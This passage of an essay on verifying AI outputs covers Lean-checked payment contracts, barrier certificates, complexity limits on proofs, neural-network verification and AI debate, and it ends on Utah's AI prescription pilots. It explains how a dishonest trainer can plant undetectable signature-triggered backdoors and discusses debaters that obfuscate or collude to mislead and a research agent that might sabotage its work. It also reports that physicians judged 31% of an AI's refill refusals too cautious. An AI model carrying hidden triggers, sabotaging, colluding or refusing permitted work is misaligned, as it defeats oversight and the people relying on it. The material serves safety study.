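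For the payment ledger, Ciliberto and colleagues state how the recorded total b must relate to what merchants charge. Total charges must not exceed the total of the issued limits, which must not exceed b. Since the contract keeps b within the budget, the charges stay within it too. The Airlock's code can ensure that every issued limit is in the ledger, but only the payment provider can ensure that no merchant charges more than its limit. Suppose the provider lets merchants exceed a limit by 5%. If €900 is already reserved and fully charged, a payment with a limit of €1,100 could cost €1,155, bringing the total to €2,055. The Airlock would have to enter €1,155 in the ledger from the start, and it would then reject the payment.

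Recording the limit before contacting the provider also helps when a connection fails. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) describes actions that take effect even though the agent receives an error or a timeout. An agent that retries such a payment may pay twice. The paper's remedy is to check whether the action succeeded before repeating it. The Airlock's ledger keeps the entry after a timeout, and a retry uses the same identification number so that the provider can recognise it as the same payment.

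Ciliberto and colleagues base their guarantee about the world on seven assumptions. None of them requires the agent to be honest or competent. For the payment budget, they could fail in these ways:

| Assumption | Example of a failure |
|---|---|
| The proof checker is sound | The kernel accepts a proof of a false statement |
| The tool models cover everything that can happen to the state | The payment tool can write a larger entry than its model allows |
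| The contract starts in order, and the control step keeps it so | The reserved total is over budget at the start |
| The Airlock runs as specified | It pays a different amount from the one in the proof |
| The record describes the world | The provider charges more than the recorded limit |
| The clauses are enough to protect what the parties care about | The budget leaves out a second bank account |
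| The agent can act only through the Airlock | The agent knows the card number and pays directly |

Lean can help with parts of this list, for instance by checking that the clauses imply a stated protection. It can't prove that the provider respects its limits, because that is a fact about a company, so the parties need evidence for it or somebody who accepts responsibility. *Alignment Contracts for Agentic Security Systems* (2026) similarly separates what Lean checks from what has to be true of the deployed system.

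Some records also become outdated. A hotel's signed confirmation shows that the hotel sent it, but the hotel may cancel the room the next day. A contract therefore has to specify whether the confirmation is enough to release the agency's fee or whether the hotel must still be holding a room for the family.

The contract itself may be flawed. A travel contract could require a flight and a hotel without requiring the dates to match, and the agent could prove that a useless trip satisfies it. Ciliberto and colleagues suggest using AI assistants to draft clauses and then look for outcomes that satisfy the clauses but nobody would want. The parties would still have to recognise those outcomes as bad.

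Rashie's system has the same problem with laws. An American rule requires brokers to have risk controls that are "reasonably designed", including limits on the size of orders. Lean can check that an order is below a limit, but not that the limit is reasonable. Rashie's claim that the system directly satisfies the rule is therefore too strong.

Even a good contract leaves many choices open. The agency's agent could stay within the family's budget and still book a hotel rated 7 that pays the agency a commission instead of a cheaper one rated 9. Deciding whether a permitted choice is wise requires judgement, as it does with advice.

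### Physical actions and guaranteed safe AI

In 2024 Dalrymple and others proposed a framework called *guaranteed safe AI*, which would support safety claims with three components. A world model describes how the environment can change, a safety specification defines which outcomes are acceptable, and a verifier checks a proof that the AI system's behaviour meets the specification in that model. Ciliberto and colleagues present their work as developing this framework for tool calls. Their tool models are the world model, the contract's clauses are the specification, and the Airlock's proof checker is the verifier.

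One of their examples resembles a physical process because stopping takes time. An agent runs jobs on rented computers within a budget, and the contract requires the current bill plus the cost of shutting everything down to stay within that budget. Suppose the budget is €1,000, the bill is €940, the jobs cost at most €60 an hour and shutting them down takes up to half an hour. Shutting down could then add €30, for a total of €970, so the contract holds. But if the Airlock waited another hour, the total could reach €940 + €60 + €30 = €1,030, so it has to stop the jobs now.

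A car needs the same kind of reserve in the form of braking distance. If it travels at speed v and its brakes can slow it by at least a metres per second every second, it can stop before an obstacle at distance d as long as

d ≥ v²/(2a)

A car travelling at 20 metres per second needs at most 40 metres to stop if its brakes slow it by at least 5 metres per second every second. If it has that much room, braking keeps it safe, because the distance to the obstacle shrinks no faster than the distance needed to stop. Suppose the car instead speeds up by 2 metres per second every second for half a second. It covers 10.25 metres and reaches 21 metres per second, from which it needs up to 44.1 metres to stop. A proof that this is safe therefore requires an initial distance of at least 54.35 metres.

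Engineers call this kind of condition a *barrier certificate*. If it is proved that no permitted action can break the condition, then in the model the car never reaches the obstacle. In *LLM2Cert* (2026), language models propose such conditions, and then an SMT solver searches for a counterexample to each one or Lean checks a proof. If the solver proves that no counterexample exists, the condition holds. For some nonlinear equations, one of the solvers can return an inconclusive answer.

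The proof depends on the value of a. On ice, a might be only 2, and the car would need 100 metres to stop instead of 40. The verifier would still accept the proof for a = 5. Engineers can measure braking on different surfaces and choose a cautious value, but other parts of the world are much harder to describe.

A proof that a self-driving car will stop in time depends on how its world model treats people. A pedestrian on the pavement could step into the road at any moment. If the model allows for that, the car can hardly pass a crowded pavement, because it can never prove that it would stop in time. If the model allows only for likely behaviour, the proof doesn't cover a pedestrian who behaves differently.

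The laws of motion limit how far a car can travel in a second, but we know of no comparable laws that limit everything a new molecule might do in a human body. We therefore have no world model in which a proof that a substance harms nobody would mean much.

Adversaries look for whatever the model leaves out, such as a sensor they can fool. A gap that would rarely matter by chance then becomes a likely cause of failure.

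The best reply is that a world model only has to include everything that could happen, not predict what will. Ciliberto and colleagues allow it to be coarse and to cover only the quantities that the contract needs. It can account for an adversary by including every move the adversary could make. The agent itself can be such an adversary, and the Airlock deals with this by restricting what the agent can reach. For a car near pedestrians, the engineers could allow for any step at up to running speed and make the car drive slowly. This gives a real guarantee but makes journeys slower.

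A second reply is to prove a narrower claim. A laboratory could prove that its agent orders only substances from an approved list, as the Airlock proves that the passport goes only to the consulate. This proof needs no model of the human body. But safety then depends entirely on the list, and the people who draw it up have no proof to rely on.

Both replies work best where somebody already controls access or knows firm limits, as with payments, documents and slow vehicles. They help little when an agent's task is to influence people or discover new biology, because a cautious model would rule out most useful actions.

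ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, built its Safeguarded AI programme around similar ideas. In 2024, after consulting experts, it moved the first call for work on applications from last place to second, so that people who know a particular field could influence the requirements sooner (*Safeguarded AI V1.2*, 2024). The change fits the difficulties above, since the people who know how a hospital or a power grid can fail rarely write the proofs.

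## Claims that something never happens

Safety requirements often have the form "this never happens". Some are exact enough for a machine to read, but nobody can supply a certificate for them that is short enough to use. A familiar example is the requirement that a program never has a certain fault.

### Faults found and faults left

In November 2026, OpenAI's *A thousand fewer paths to root* described one automated run that found 948 faults in Linux, each of which would let an ordinary user take full control of the computer. The run also wrote a patch for each fault, and it cost $1.2 million. A working demonstration is a good certificate for such a fault, because anyone can run it on a spare machine and see whether the user gains control.

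The 948 demonstrations don't show how many faults remain. OpenAI also reports that stronger models find more faults, so a model may find nothing only because it is too weak. According to TechSpot (2026), a Linux release used to fix about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities, and AI systems have now pushed the number to nearly 2,000.

People can estimate the remainder. HackerOne's *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow* supposes that two equally thorough hunts follow one another and that each finds the same share of the faults still present. If they find n₁ and n₂ faults, the original number was

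n₁² / (n₁ − n₂)

Suppose the first hunt finds 80 faults and the second finds 60. The second found three quarters as many as the first, so the first must have removed a quarter of all the faults, which makes the total 320. That leaves 180 after both hunts. If an AI system finds 800 and then 720, the estimated total is 8,000.

The formula fails if there are faults that neither team's methods can detect. With another thousand such faults, the teams would still find 80 and 60, and the estimate would still be 320.

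Even a claim that something exists needs a person's judgement if it comes without a demonstration that others can run. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports more than 29,000 candidate faults, of which people had managed to review about 6,000.

Some faults are hard to recognise even when they occur. A testing program can watch for crashes without knowing what the software is for. But a shop's software that applies a discount twice charges the wrong price without crashing. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) calls such faults logic bugs. The software breaks a rule about how it should work, often one that nobody has written down.

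The researchers tested four ways of finding them with the model Claude Mythos 5, using 21 known bugs from four open-source libraries. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws*, gives the results:

| Method | Found without being told the rule | Found once told the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing the code | 11 | 20 |
| Writing informal proofs of correctness | 8 | 21 |
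| Fuzzing (trying many generated inputs) | 0 | 1 |
| Symbolic execution (reasoning about paths through the code) | 0 | 2 confirmed |

The main thing the two better methods lacked was the rule itself. To score the test, the researchers ran each input the model submitted on both the faulty version and the repaired one, and counted a success if the results differed. That check works only when somebody has already repaired the bug, so it can't confirm a new bug.

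Once a rule exists, programs can test it. Anthropic had an agent write such rules as tests for popular Python libraries, and the agent found hundreds of potential bugs.

For some rules, proofs can go further than tests. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries and also found old bugs. The proofs cover 239 entry points, the places where outside data enters a program. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs show that the program exits normally on inputs under 64 megabytes, without a crash, a memory error or a failed internal check. Testing could not cover all of these inputs, because their number has more than 150 million digits.

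The proofs assume a model of the processor and of Linux, and they don't rule out wrong results. Never crashing means much the same thing for every program, so one form of statement worked for all 123 libraries. A claim that a program has no faults, however, can't be stated formally until somebody writes down every rule the program should follow.

### Short certificates for yes and for no

Even if someone has written down the rule, the proof that it always holds may be too long. Complexity theory, which studies how much computation problems need, gives reasons to expect this for some rules.

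*NP* is the class of yes-or-no questions for which every "yes" has a short certificate that a program can check quickly. "Short" means the certificate's length grows no faster than a fixed power of the question's length, such as its square, and "quickly" means the same kind of limit applies to the checker's running time. *coNP* is the class of questions for which every "no" has such a certificate. "Is this graph planar?" is in both classes, because a "yes" comes with an embedding and a "no" with a Kuratowski subgraph. "Is this formula satisfiable?" is in NP, because a satisfying assignment is short and quick to check, but nobody knows whether it is also in coNP.

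If every unsatisfiable formula had a short proof in some fixed format, NP and coNP would be the same class. Stephen Cook proved in 1971 that any question in NP can be translated into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when the answer is "yes", so a "no" becomes an unsatisfiable formula. A short proof that the formula is unsatisfiable would then be a short certificate for the "no", which would put NP inside coNP. Swapping "yes" and "no" shows that coNP would also lie inside NP.

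Most theorists expect NP and coNP to differ, but proving it would also settle the better-known question of whether P, the class of questions that a program can answer quickly, equals NP. If P equalled NP, the record of a quick run would be a short certificate for a "no" as well as a "yes", so NP would equal coNP. A proof that P differs from NP wouldn't be enough to separate NP from coNP, though. Go Check Yourself's *Complexity theory and proof complexity* (2026) listed both questions as open on 5 December.

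Lower bounds on computation are universal claims because they cover every possible algorithm. In November 2026, AI models proved two that had seemed far off. *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026) describes proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI that VP differs from VNP, a central algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP. A day later, OpenAI proved that multiplying two n × n matrices takes about n^2.25 steps and no fewer. Aaronson had never expected any bound above n² to be much easier to prove than P ≠ NP (*HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, 2026).

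Freivalds's test checks a matrix product in about n² steps. Given the matrix result, finding the product for n = 10,000 now provably takes ten times as many steps as checking it, ignoring constant factors.

Another result in October went the other way. The *exponential time hypothesis* held that any method for 3-SAT, the satisfiability problem with at most three literals in each clause, takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables. People had used the hypothesis to judge how long hard problems must take (Pearl 2026, *OpenAI Trumpet's 3 More Math and Science Results*). OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* announced that it is false. For any base above 1, however close to 1, some method therefore solves 3-SAT with n variables in time that grows no faster than that base to the power n.

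McConnell and colleagues argued that a complete record of a run can serve as a certificate if the program has a correctness proof. By that argument, unsatisfiable 3-SAT formulas have certificates that grow more slowly than believers in the hypothesis would have guessed. These certificates may still be far too long to use, and nobody has shown that their length is polynomial in the size of the formula, as NP requires.

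### More pigeons than holes

Mathematicians have shown that some certificates must be long in particular proof formats. The standard example is the claim that n + 1 pigeons cannot sit in n holes with at most one pigeon in each. The formula has a variable for each pair of a pigeon and a hole, which is true if the pigeon sits in that hole. One clause per pigeon requires it to have a hole, and one clause for each hole and each pair of pigeons prevents the two from sharing it. With 11 pigeons and 10 holes, this takes 110 variables and 11 + 10 · 55 = 561 clauses.

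Counting shows that the formula is unsatisfiable, but *resolution*, the simplest kind of proof for SAT, has no counting step. Each resolution step takes two clauses, one containing x and the other ¬x, and combines their remaining literals. Armin Haken proved in 1985 that the length of the shortest resolution proof of the pigeonhole formulas grows exponentially with n. The RUP steps in SAT certificates only abbreviate sequences of resolution steps, so certificates made only of RUP steps also grow exponentially.

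RAT steps keep the proof short because they let it introduce new variables. The proof removes the last pigeon and the last hole. If another pigeon was in the last hole, it moves to the hole that the last pigeon left. The new variables describe the resulting arrangement, which has n pigeons in n − 1 holes, with no two sharing a hole. Repeating the step eventually leaves two pigeons and one hole, which is a contradiction because they would have to share it. The length of the proof grows only as a fixed power of n.

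A proof that is impractically long in one format can be short in another. Nobody has found formulas that are provably hard for DRAT, and Go Check Yourself lists the question as open even for weaker systems. Many large formulas that arise in practice are also manageable. Computational Complexity's *AI and Intro Theory* (2025) notes that people used to give up on a problem once it was shown to be as hard as any in NP, but now they try other tools.

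Perfect play in chess is harder to certify. "White can force a win from here" means that White has a move such that, whatever Black replies, White has another move, and so on until White wins. A certificate has to include an answer to every reply. If Black has 30 replies each time, ten moves produce 30¹⁰ lines of play, about 590 trillion. A program that beats every human player therefore gives no proof that its moves were the best.

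Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved in 1981 that, for chess generalised to boards of any size, every method of deciding such questions takes exponential time in the worst case. Short certificates might still exist, since finding a certificate can take much longer than checking it, but hardly anyone expects them to.

### Proofs about neural networks

The same difference between "yes" and "no" appears when engineers ask whether a neural network can go wrong. Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which add up their inputs, each multiplied by a fixed weight, and return the total, or 0 if the total is negative. A typical safety claim is that the network correctly classifies every image that differs only slightly from a given photograph of a stop sign.

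An image that the network gets wrong refutes the claim, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) notes that one can confirm this by running the image through the network. If no such image exists, the verifier has to cover the whole region by splitting the problem into cases according to which units return 0.

Take a network with one input x that returns ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and the claim that for x between −1 and 1 the output never reaches 1.5. If x ≥ 0, the output is x. A counterexample would have to satisfy

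x ≤ 1 and −x ≤ −1.5

Adding the two inequalities gives 0 ≤ −0.5, which is impossible. If x ≤ 0, the output is −x, so a counterexample would have to satisfy −x ≤ 1 and x ≤ −1.5, and adding these gives the same contradiction. The certificate consists of the two cases and, for each, the multipliers 1 and 1 applied to the inequalities before adding them.

Mathematicians call such a list of multipliers a *Farkas certificate*. The checker in *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) tests that no multiplier is negative, that the variables cancel and that the right-hand sides add up to less than 0. Solvers usually calculate with rounded numbers, so a total of −0.0000001 might only be a rounding error. *Proof-Carrying Verification for ReLU Networks via Rational Certificates* (2025) therefore has the solver export its multipliers as exact fractions, which a checker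 adds up without rounding, so users don't have to trust the solver.

Each case is easy to check, but forty units that could each be on or off give 2⁴⁰ cases, about a trillion. Verifiers avoid most of the splitting by showing that a unit's total stays positive, or stays negative, throughout the region. They also reuse facts from one case in others. But no such method can keep every proof short unless NP equals coNP. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that a ReLU network can encode any SAT formula, so that some input breaks the safety claim exactly when the formula has a solution. A short proof for every safe network would therefore give a short proof for every unsatisfiable formula.

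The first proof-producing verifier worked on networks that advise aircraft how to avoid collisions, each with 300 ReLU units. Other tools handle larger networks without producing checkable proofs, though *BlockCert* (2025) still refers to guarantees for "moderately sized models", and large language models have billions of weights. BlockCert makes a narrower claim about the transformer, the type of network behind language models. It replaces one block of the network with a simpler version and certifies how closely the two agree on a given set of inputs, but it guarantees nothing about other inputs.

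Connecting such results to proofs about whole machines means trusting more components. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) links verified properties of a network to a proof assistant, so that a proof about a vehicle can use a fact about its controller. For now, the proof assistant accepts the network solver's result without checking a certificate. Researchers also train networks to serve as barrier certificates, but these must still be proved valid.

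### Triggers that nobody can find

A network may have a fault that is easy to demonstrate but practically impossible to find. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser et al., 2022) shows how a dishonest trainer can build such a fault, called a *backdoor*, into any classifier.

One backdoor construction uses a digital signature, a string that only the holder of a secret key can compute for a given message but anyone can check. The trainer adds a component that treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the network gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly as before. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to see any difference, so ordinary testing finds nothing, however long it goes on. The trainer can demonstrate the backdoor with a single input.

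A tester who can read the network's weights might notice the component that checks signatures. But Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for certain training methods that start from random numbers, a trainer who chooses those numbers dishonestly can hide a backdoor even from someone who has the weights and all the training data. They also describe a classifier that can be fooled by a small change to any input, yet nobody can tell it apart from one that resists such changes.

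These results assume that standard cryptography is secure, and the stronger one covers only specific training methods and requires a dishonest trainer. A buyer who supplied the random numbers for training would block that attack. But the theorem means that no efficient inspection of a finished network can rule out every hidden trigger.

### What a safety case has to claim

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a stated use. Its main claim covers everything the system will do in that use, so certificates for individual outputs can't establish it.

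Tests can give statistical support to a claim that something never happens. If 3,000 tests, chosen at random from the inputs the system will receive, produce no failures, the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000 with 95% confidence, because at that rate 3,000 successes in a row would have a probability of only about 5% (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). But a system that handles a million requests a day could still fail nearly a thousand times a day. The bound also applies only if the inputs in use resemble the tested ones, and they won't if somebody holds the secret key to a backdoor.

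Engineers can sometimes claim that a small checker blocks every bad output, rather than that the model never produces one. The Airlock does this for payments. This approach works only where a formal rule can stop a bad output. It can't support a claim such as "the system never misleads its users", because no checker recognises every misleading sentence.

### Random questions instead of a long proof

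A short conversation between the checker and the producer can sometimes establish a universal claim that has no short certificate. In an *interactive proof*, which researchers including Goldwasser introduced in the 1980s, the checker asks the producer randomly chosen questions and has only a very small chance of accepting a false claim.

The *sum-check protocol* of 1990 shows how this works. Take

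f(x, y) = x + 2y + xy

and the claim that the values of f add up to 7 when x and y are each 0 or 1. The four values are 0, 1, 2 and 4, so the claim is true. The checker could add them up, but with 300 variables there would be 2³⁰⁰ values.

All arithmetic is modulo 101. The producer first sends the sum over y alone, with x left open as X:

f(X, 0) + f(X, 1) = X + (X + 2 + X) = 3X + 2

The checker tests that the values of this expression at X = 0 and X = 1, which are 2 and 5, add up to 7. It then picks a random number for X, say 10, and the expression gives 32. The producer must now show that f(10, 0) + f(10, 1) = 32, and sends f(10, Y) = 12Y + 10. The values at 0 and 1 are 10 and 22, which add up to 32. The checker picks a random Y, say 7, and 12Y + 10 gives 94. Only then does the checker calculate f directly, at the single point (10, 7), and it gets the same value, 10 + 14 + 70 = 94.

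Suppose a dishonest producer claims that the sum is 8:

| Step | Honest producer | Dishonest producer |
|---|---|---|
| Claimed sum | 7 | 8 |
| First message | 3X + 2 | 4X + 2 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 2 + 5 = 7 | 2 + 6 = 8 |
| Value at X = 10 | 32 | 42 |
| Second message | 12Y + 10 | 22Y + 10 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 10 + 22 = 32 | 10 + 32 = 42 |
| Value at Y = 7 | 94 | 164, which leaves 63 |
| f(10, 7) | 94, accept | 94, reject |

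The false first message has to differ from 3X + 2, and two different lines meet in at most one point. Here that point is X = 0, so the false claim would have passed for only one of the 101 possible choices. The second round gives the producer one more such chance, so the false claim passes with probability at most 2/101. With a nineteen-digit prime in place of 101, this probability is negligible.

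To apply this to SAT, the parties turn the formula into arithmetic. The clause x₁ ∨ ¬x₂, for example, becomes 1 − (1 − x₁)x₂, which is 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The product of all the clauses is 1 for a solution and 0 for any other assignment, so its sum over all assignments is the number of solutions, and the formula is unsatisfiable exactly when this sum is 0. With 300 variables, the checker needs 300 rounds and a prime larger than 2³⁰⁰, so that the sum modulo the prime is 0 only if there are no solutions.

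Adi Shamir extended the method in 1990 to every question that a program can decide with a modest amount of memory, however long it takes. That includes chess on large boards if the rules suitably limit the number of moves.

The method helps only partly with universal claims. The checker does little work, but the producer may have to add up exponentially many terms, whereas a SAT solver often finds a proof without considering most assignments. The claim also has to be an exact formula that both sides can turn into arithmetic. Outsiders can't trust a record of the conversation as they can a stored certificate, because a producer who knew the random numbers in advance could cheat, as with Freivalds's test. Many cryptographic proofs solve this problem by computing the "random" numbers from the producer's own messages, which requires a further cryptographic assumption.

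### From interactive proofs to AI debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed *debate* as a way for people to supervise AI systems that know more than they do. Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, and a human judge decides who has won. As in an interactive proof, a weak judge questions powerful parties that nobody has to trust, and each step reduces a large claim to a smaller one. Debate relies on the opponent to expose false claims, whereas sum-check uses random numbers.

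In a debate over whether White has a forced win in chess, the judge can't examine every line of play. But if White doesn't have one, a perfect opponent playing Black can refute each of White's moves, so one game is enough to show the judge that the claim is false. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters and a judge who has limited time, debate can settle the same questions as Shamir's interactive proofs.

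The judge can also settle a dispute over a long calculation quickly. Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a million steps. The judge asks both for their result at the halfway point. If they agree there, the dispute is in the second half, and otherwise it is in the first. After 20 such questions, only one step remains for the judge to check, because 2²⁰ is a little over a million. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) proves in a more general setting that the number of bits the judge has to read grows only logarithmically with the size of the computation.

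In early versions of debate theory, the honest debater could need far more computing power than anyone has. In 2023, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras proposed a protocol in which the honest debater needs only a moderate amount, even against an opponent with vastly more.

Beth Barnes and Christiano had raised a harder problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can present an argument with so many steps that neither side can find the wrong one, although both know there probably is one. Suppose a conclusion depends on 1,000 independent steps. If each step is 99.99% likely to be right, the conclusion is about 90% likely, but if each is 99.9% likely, the conclusion is only about 37% likely. A judge who can't tell 99.9% from 99.99% for a single step can't tell whether to believe the conclusion.

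Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues answer this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover splits the claim into smaller ones, and an estimator gives each a probability. The estimator only has to give probabilities that the prover can't show to be wrong, and doesn't have to find the flaw in the argument. An honest estimator wins on average against a dishonest prover, using a comparable amount of computation. An honest prover can always win if the smaller claims can be solved and the argument is *stable*, meaning that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion.

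The protocol rejects the thousand-step argument because it isn't stable, even when it is correct. Rejecting a correct argument is safer than accepting a wrong one, but nobody knows how many important true claims have a stable argument. The protocol could reject a true theorem with a long proof that a proof assistant would accept.

Debate also can't use the algebra of sum-check. The producer and checker can turn a SAT formula into a polynomial because they know the formula. Human judgement isn't a known formula, so no one can evaluate it at X = 10. Irving and a colleague argued in the 2025 post *The need to relativise in debate* that theorems about debate should therefore hold even if the judge's opinions come from a black box. Bisecting a long calculation meets this condition, because a person can be asked about a single step.

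A debater can mislead a judge without stating anything false, by choosing which facts to mention. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), a project with the Australian AI Safety Institute, cites research on groups of AI agents that collude to manipulate beliefs with true statements. An opponent can supply the missing facts, but only if it is really trying to win, and two copies of the same model might not be trying to beat each other.

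*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) sets out what a safety case would need beyond the theorems for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research. The argument has four parts: that training has made the agent good at debate, that being good at debate makes it mostly honest, that it won't become much less honest in use, and that the work can tolerate some errors. None of these has a certificate. The last part requires only that errors be rare enough, not that they never happen. That may be enough for research that colleagues can repeat, but not for an agent that could do irreversible harm in one step.

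## Advice, forecasts and other judgments

Medicine has to tolerate some errors too. In a one-year pilot that began in Utah in October 2026, an AI system prescribes acne treatments to new patients without an office visit. A program could check parts of each prescription, but nobody knows how to write a certificate for the claim that matters most to the patient, which is that the treatment is right for them.

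The system is an app called Nolla Derm, from the New York company Nolla Health. According to ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026), users prove their identity, give consent, answer a questionnaire and scan their face from five angles. Within 10 to 15 minutes the app returns a treatment plan and, if appropriate, a prescription. Sunil's *Utah launches AI pilot allowing acne prescriptions without a doctor* (2026) reports that the app calculates a severity score and that severe or complex cases go to a doctor. According to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the pilot covers only adults and only treatments applied to the skin, and the app can only choose from treatment pathways that people approved in advance.

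### What a program can check in a prescription

Suppose the app prescribes a gel with 0.1% adapalene, a common acne drug, once a day to a woman of 24. A checker that has the permitted list and her record could test four things:

- She is at least 18.
- The list includes this gel in this strength.
- The list allows one application a day.
- No medicine, allergy or condition in her record rules out the gel.

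Each test is a comparison or a search through a short list, and it works no matter how the app chose the gel. Even a hijacked app couldn't get an oral antibiotic past the checker. Utah has a separate pilot for refills, run by Doctronic. The company's co-founder told Fierce Healthcare, in *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*, that the system checks for drug interactions at every renewal. Tests like these give a *partial certificate*, which proves that the prescription breaks none of the listed rules. A proof can similarly show that an agent's payment stays within its budget.

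The fourth test covers only what is in the record. If the woman is pregnant and doesn't know it, the checker will accept the gel, although doctors generally advise against adapalene in pregnancy. A critic of the refill pilot similarly points out in Drug Topics (2026), a trade publication for pharmacists, that a pharmacist can measure the blood pressure of a patient who wants more lisinopril, a blood pressure drug, but Doctronic's system can't.

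None of the four tests shows that the gel is right for her, either. She may have rosacea, which can look like acne and which adapalene can irritate. She may prefer a few spots to weeks of dry skin. Even if her spots clear up, that won't show the gel was right for her, because spots often clear up without treatment.

Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 patients in a trial recover with the gel and 40 of 100 similar patients recover without it. The gel must then help at least 20 in 100. It could help as many as 60, if it also prevented the other 40 from recovering. The trial results are consistent with both cases and don't identify the patients who benefited, so a woman whose skin clears up after using the gel can't know whether it helped her.

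### Physicians in place of a certificate

The Utah pilot relies on physicians for this part of the judgment and reduces their role in stages. ABC News quotes the company's description:

| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The first 100 | Two physicians independently approve each prescription before the patient gets it |
| 2 | Up to 500 | The app prescribes directly, and a physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
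| 3 | Later patients | A physician reviews a 10% sample each month, and every case with a side effect or an escalation |

ASCO AI in Oncology gives different intervals, with daily reviews in the second stage and weekly samples in the third. To move to the next stage, the company needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state.

In the first stage, each prescription is backed by the opinions of two physicians. By the third, physicians review only a sample, and most patients get a prescription that no physician will look at unless something goes wrong. The sample is used to estimate how often the app makes mistakes. Suppose the app issues 2,000 prescriptions in a month and ten are wrong. A sample of 200 will include one of the ten on average, and about 35% of the time it will include none (0.9¹⁰). A patient outside the sample learns only that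 most prescriptions are probably fine. A certificate would show her that her own prescription was right, though it would give no information about anyone else's.

Small samples also make the targets easier to meet by luck. An app with a true agreement rate of 90% would reach at least 95 agreements in 100 cases about one time in 17. A serious side effect that affects one patient in 100 has a 37% chance of not appearing among the first 100 patients.

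Whether a physician agrees with an AI's recommendation doesn't settle whether it is right, either. Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of the app's recommendations. The refill pilot's early results are easier to interpret because they include second opinions. According to Fierce Healthcare, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the AI recommended. When they didn't, they asked for more information and a second physician reviewed the case, usually without sharing the concern. In 97% of cases, at least one physician thought the renewal was appropriate.

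The higher figure is generous because only disputed renewals got a second opinion, which could only raise it, while second opinions on the rest might have lowered it. The sample was small and the physicians worked with Doctronic, though the state has started an independent review. Physicians judged 31% of the AI's refusals too cautious, and Doctronic says it can adjust the system to approve more. That would probably raise the agreement on refusals but could also let through more renewals that should have gone to a doctor.

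Utah's other safeguards concern the company and its product. Under the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process*, outside experts review each proposal and the office tries to make the product fail. The office's contract with Nolla, *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), grants relief from certain state rules but expressly does not endorse the technology. It also forbids the company to disclaim liability for harm in its terms of service. An injured patient can therefore seek compensation, which is useful because nobody could prove beforehand that the prescription was right.

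### Forecasts, legal advice and summaries

Other kinds of advice split in a similar way. If an AI system gives a 70% chance of rain tomorrow, a dry day doesn't show that it was wrong. People can score forecasts after the event, for example with the *Brier score*, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. If the true probability is q, the average score is

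(p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Lower scores are better, so forecasters do best on average by giving the probability they believe. But the second term remains even for a perfect forecaster. With q = 0.7 it is 0.21, so a single score gives little information about whether the forecast was good. A long record of low scores is a reason to trust the forecaster, but certificates were meant to remove the need for that trust.

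A program can reject some forecasts before the event because they are inconsistent, although consistent forecasts can still be badly wrong. For example, if a system gives a 50% chance that a company will launch a product next year and a 60% chance that it will launch the product and make a profit on it, the two forecasts contradict each other.

Legal advice also depends on the client's own values. Suppose an AI system recommends accepting a settlement of €50,000. Going to court would cost €20,000 and a win would bring €150,000, and the system puts the chance of winning at 40%. Suing is then worth 0.4 · 150,000 − 20,000 = €40,000 on average, less than the settlement. A program can check this arithmetic and confirm that the cited judgments exist. In 2023 a judge fined two New York lawyers for filing a brief with cases that ChatGPT had invented, which such a check would have caught. It usually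 takes a lawyer to decide whether a real judgment supports the argument.

The 40% is a forecast. Even without it, the calculation proves that suing is better on average only if the chance of winning is above 70,000/150,000, or about 47%. So a program could certify the statement "if the chance is below 46% and the client cares only about the average amount of money, accept". This certificate depends on its conditions, just as the certificate from a binary search proves that a number is missing only if the list is sorted. The client may care more about a public verdict than about money, or know that the main witness is about to move abroad.

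A program can search the original papers for every quotation and number in a research summary, but it would find nothing wrong with a summary that accurately quotes four trials in which a drug worked and leaves out six in which it didn't. The checker for sorted lists in McConnell and colleagues' survey would also miss omitted items if it didn't compare the output with the original list. To catch omissions in a summary, the reviewer can fix a search rule in advance, and the program can then check that the summary accounts for every paper the rule finds, with a reason for each one it excludes. People still have to decide whether the rule and the reasons are fair.

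### Good arguments for false claims

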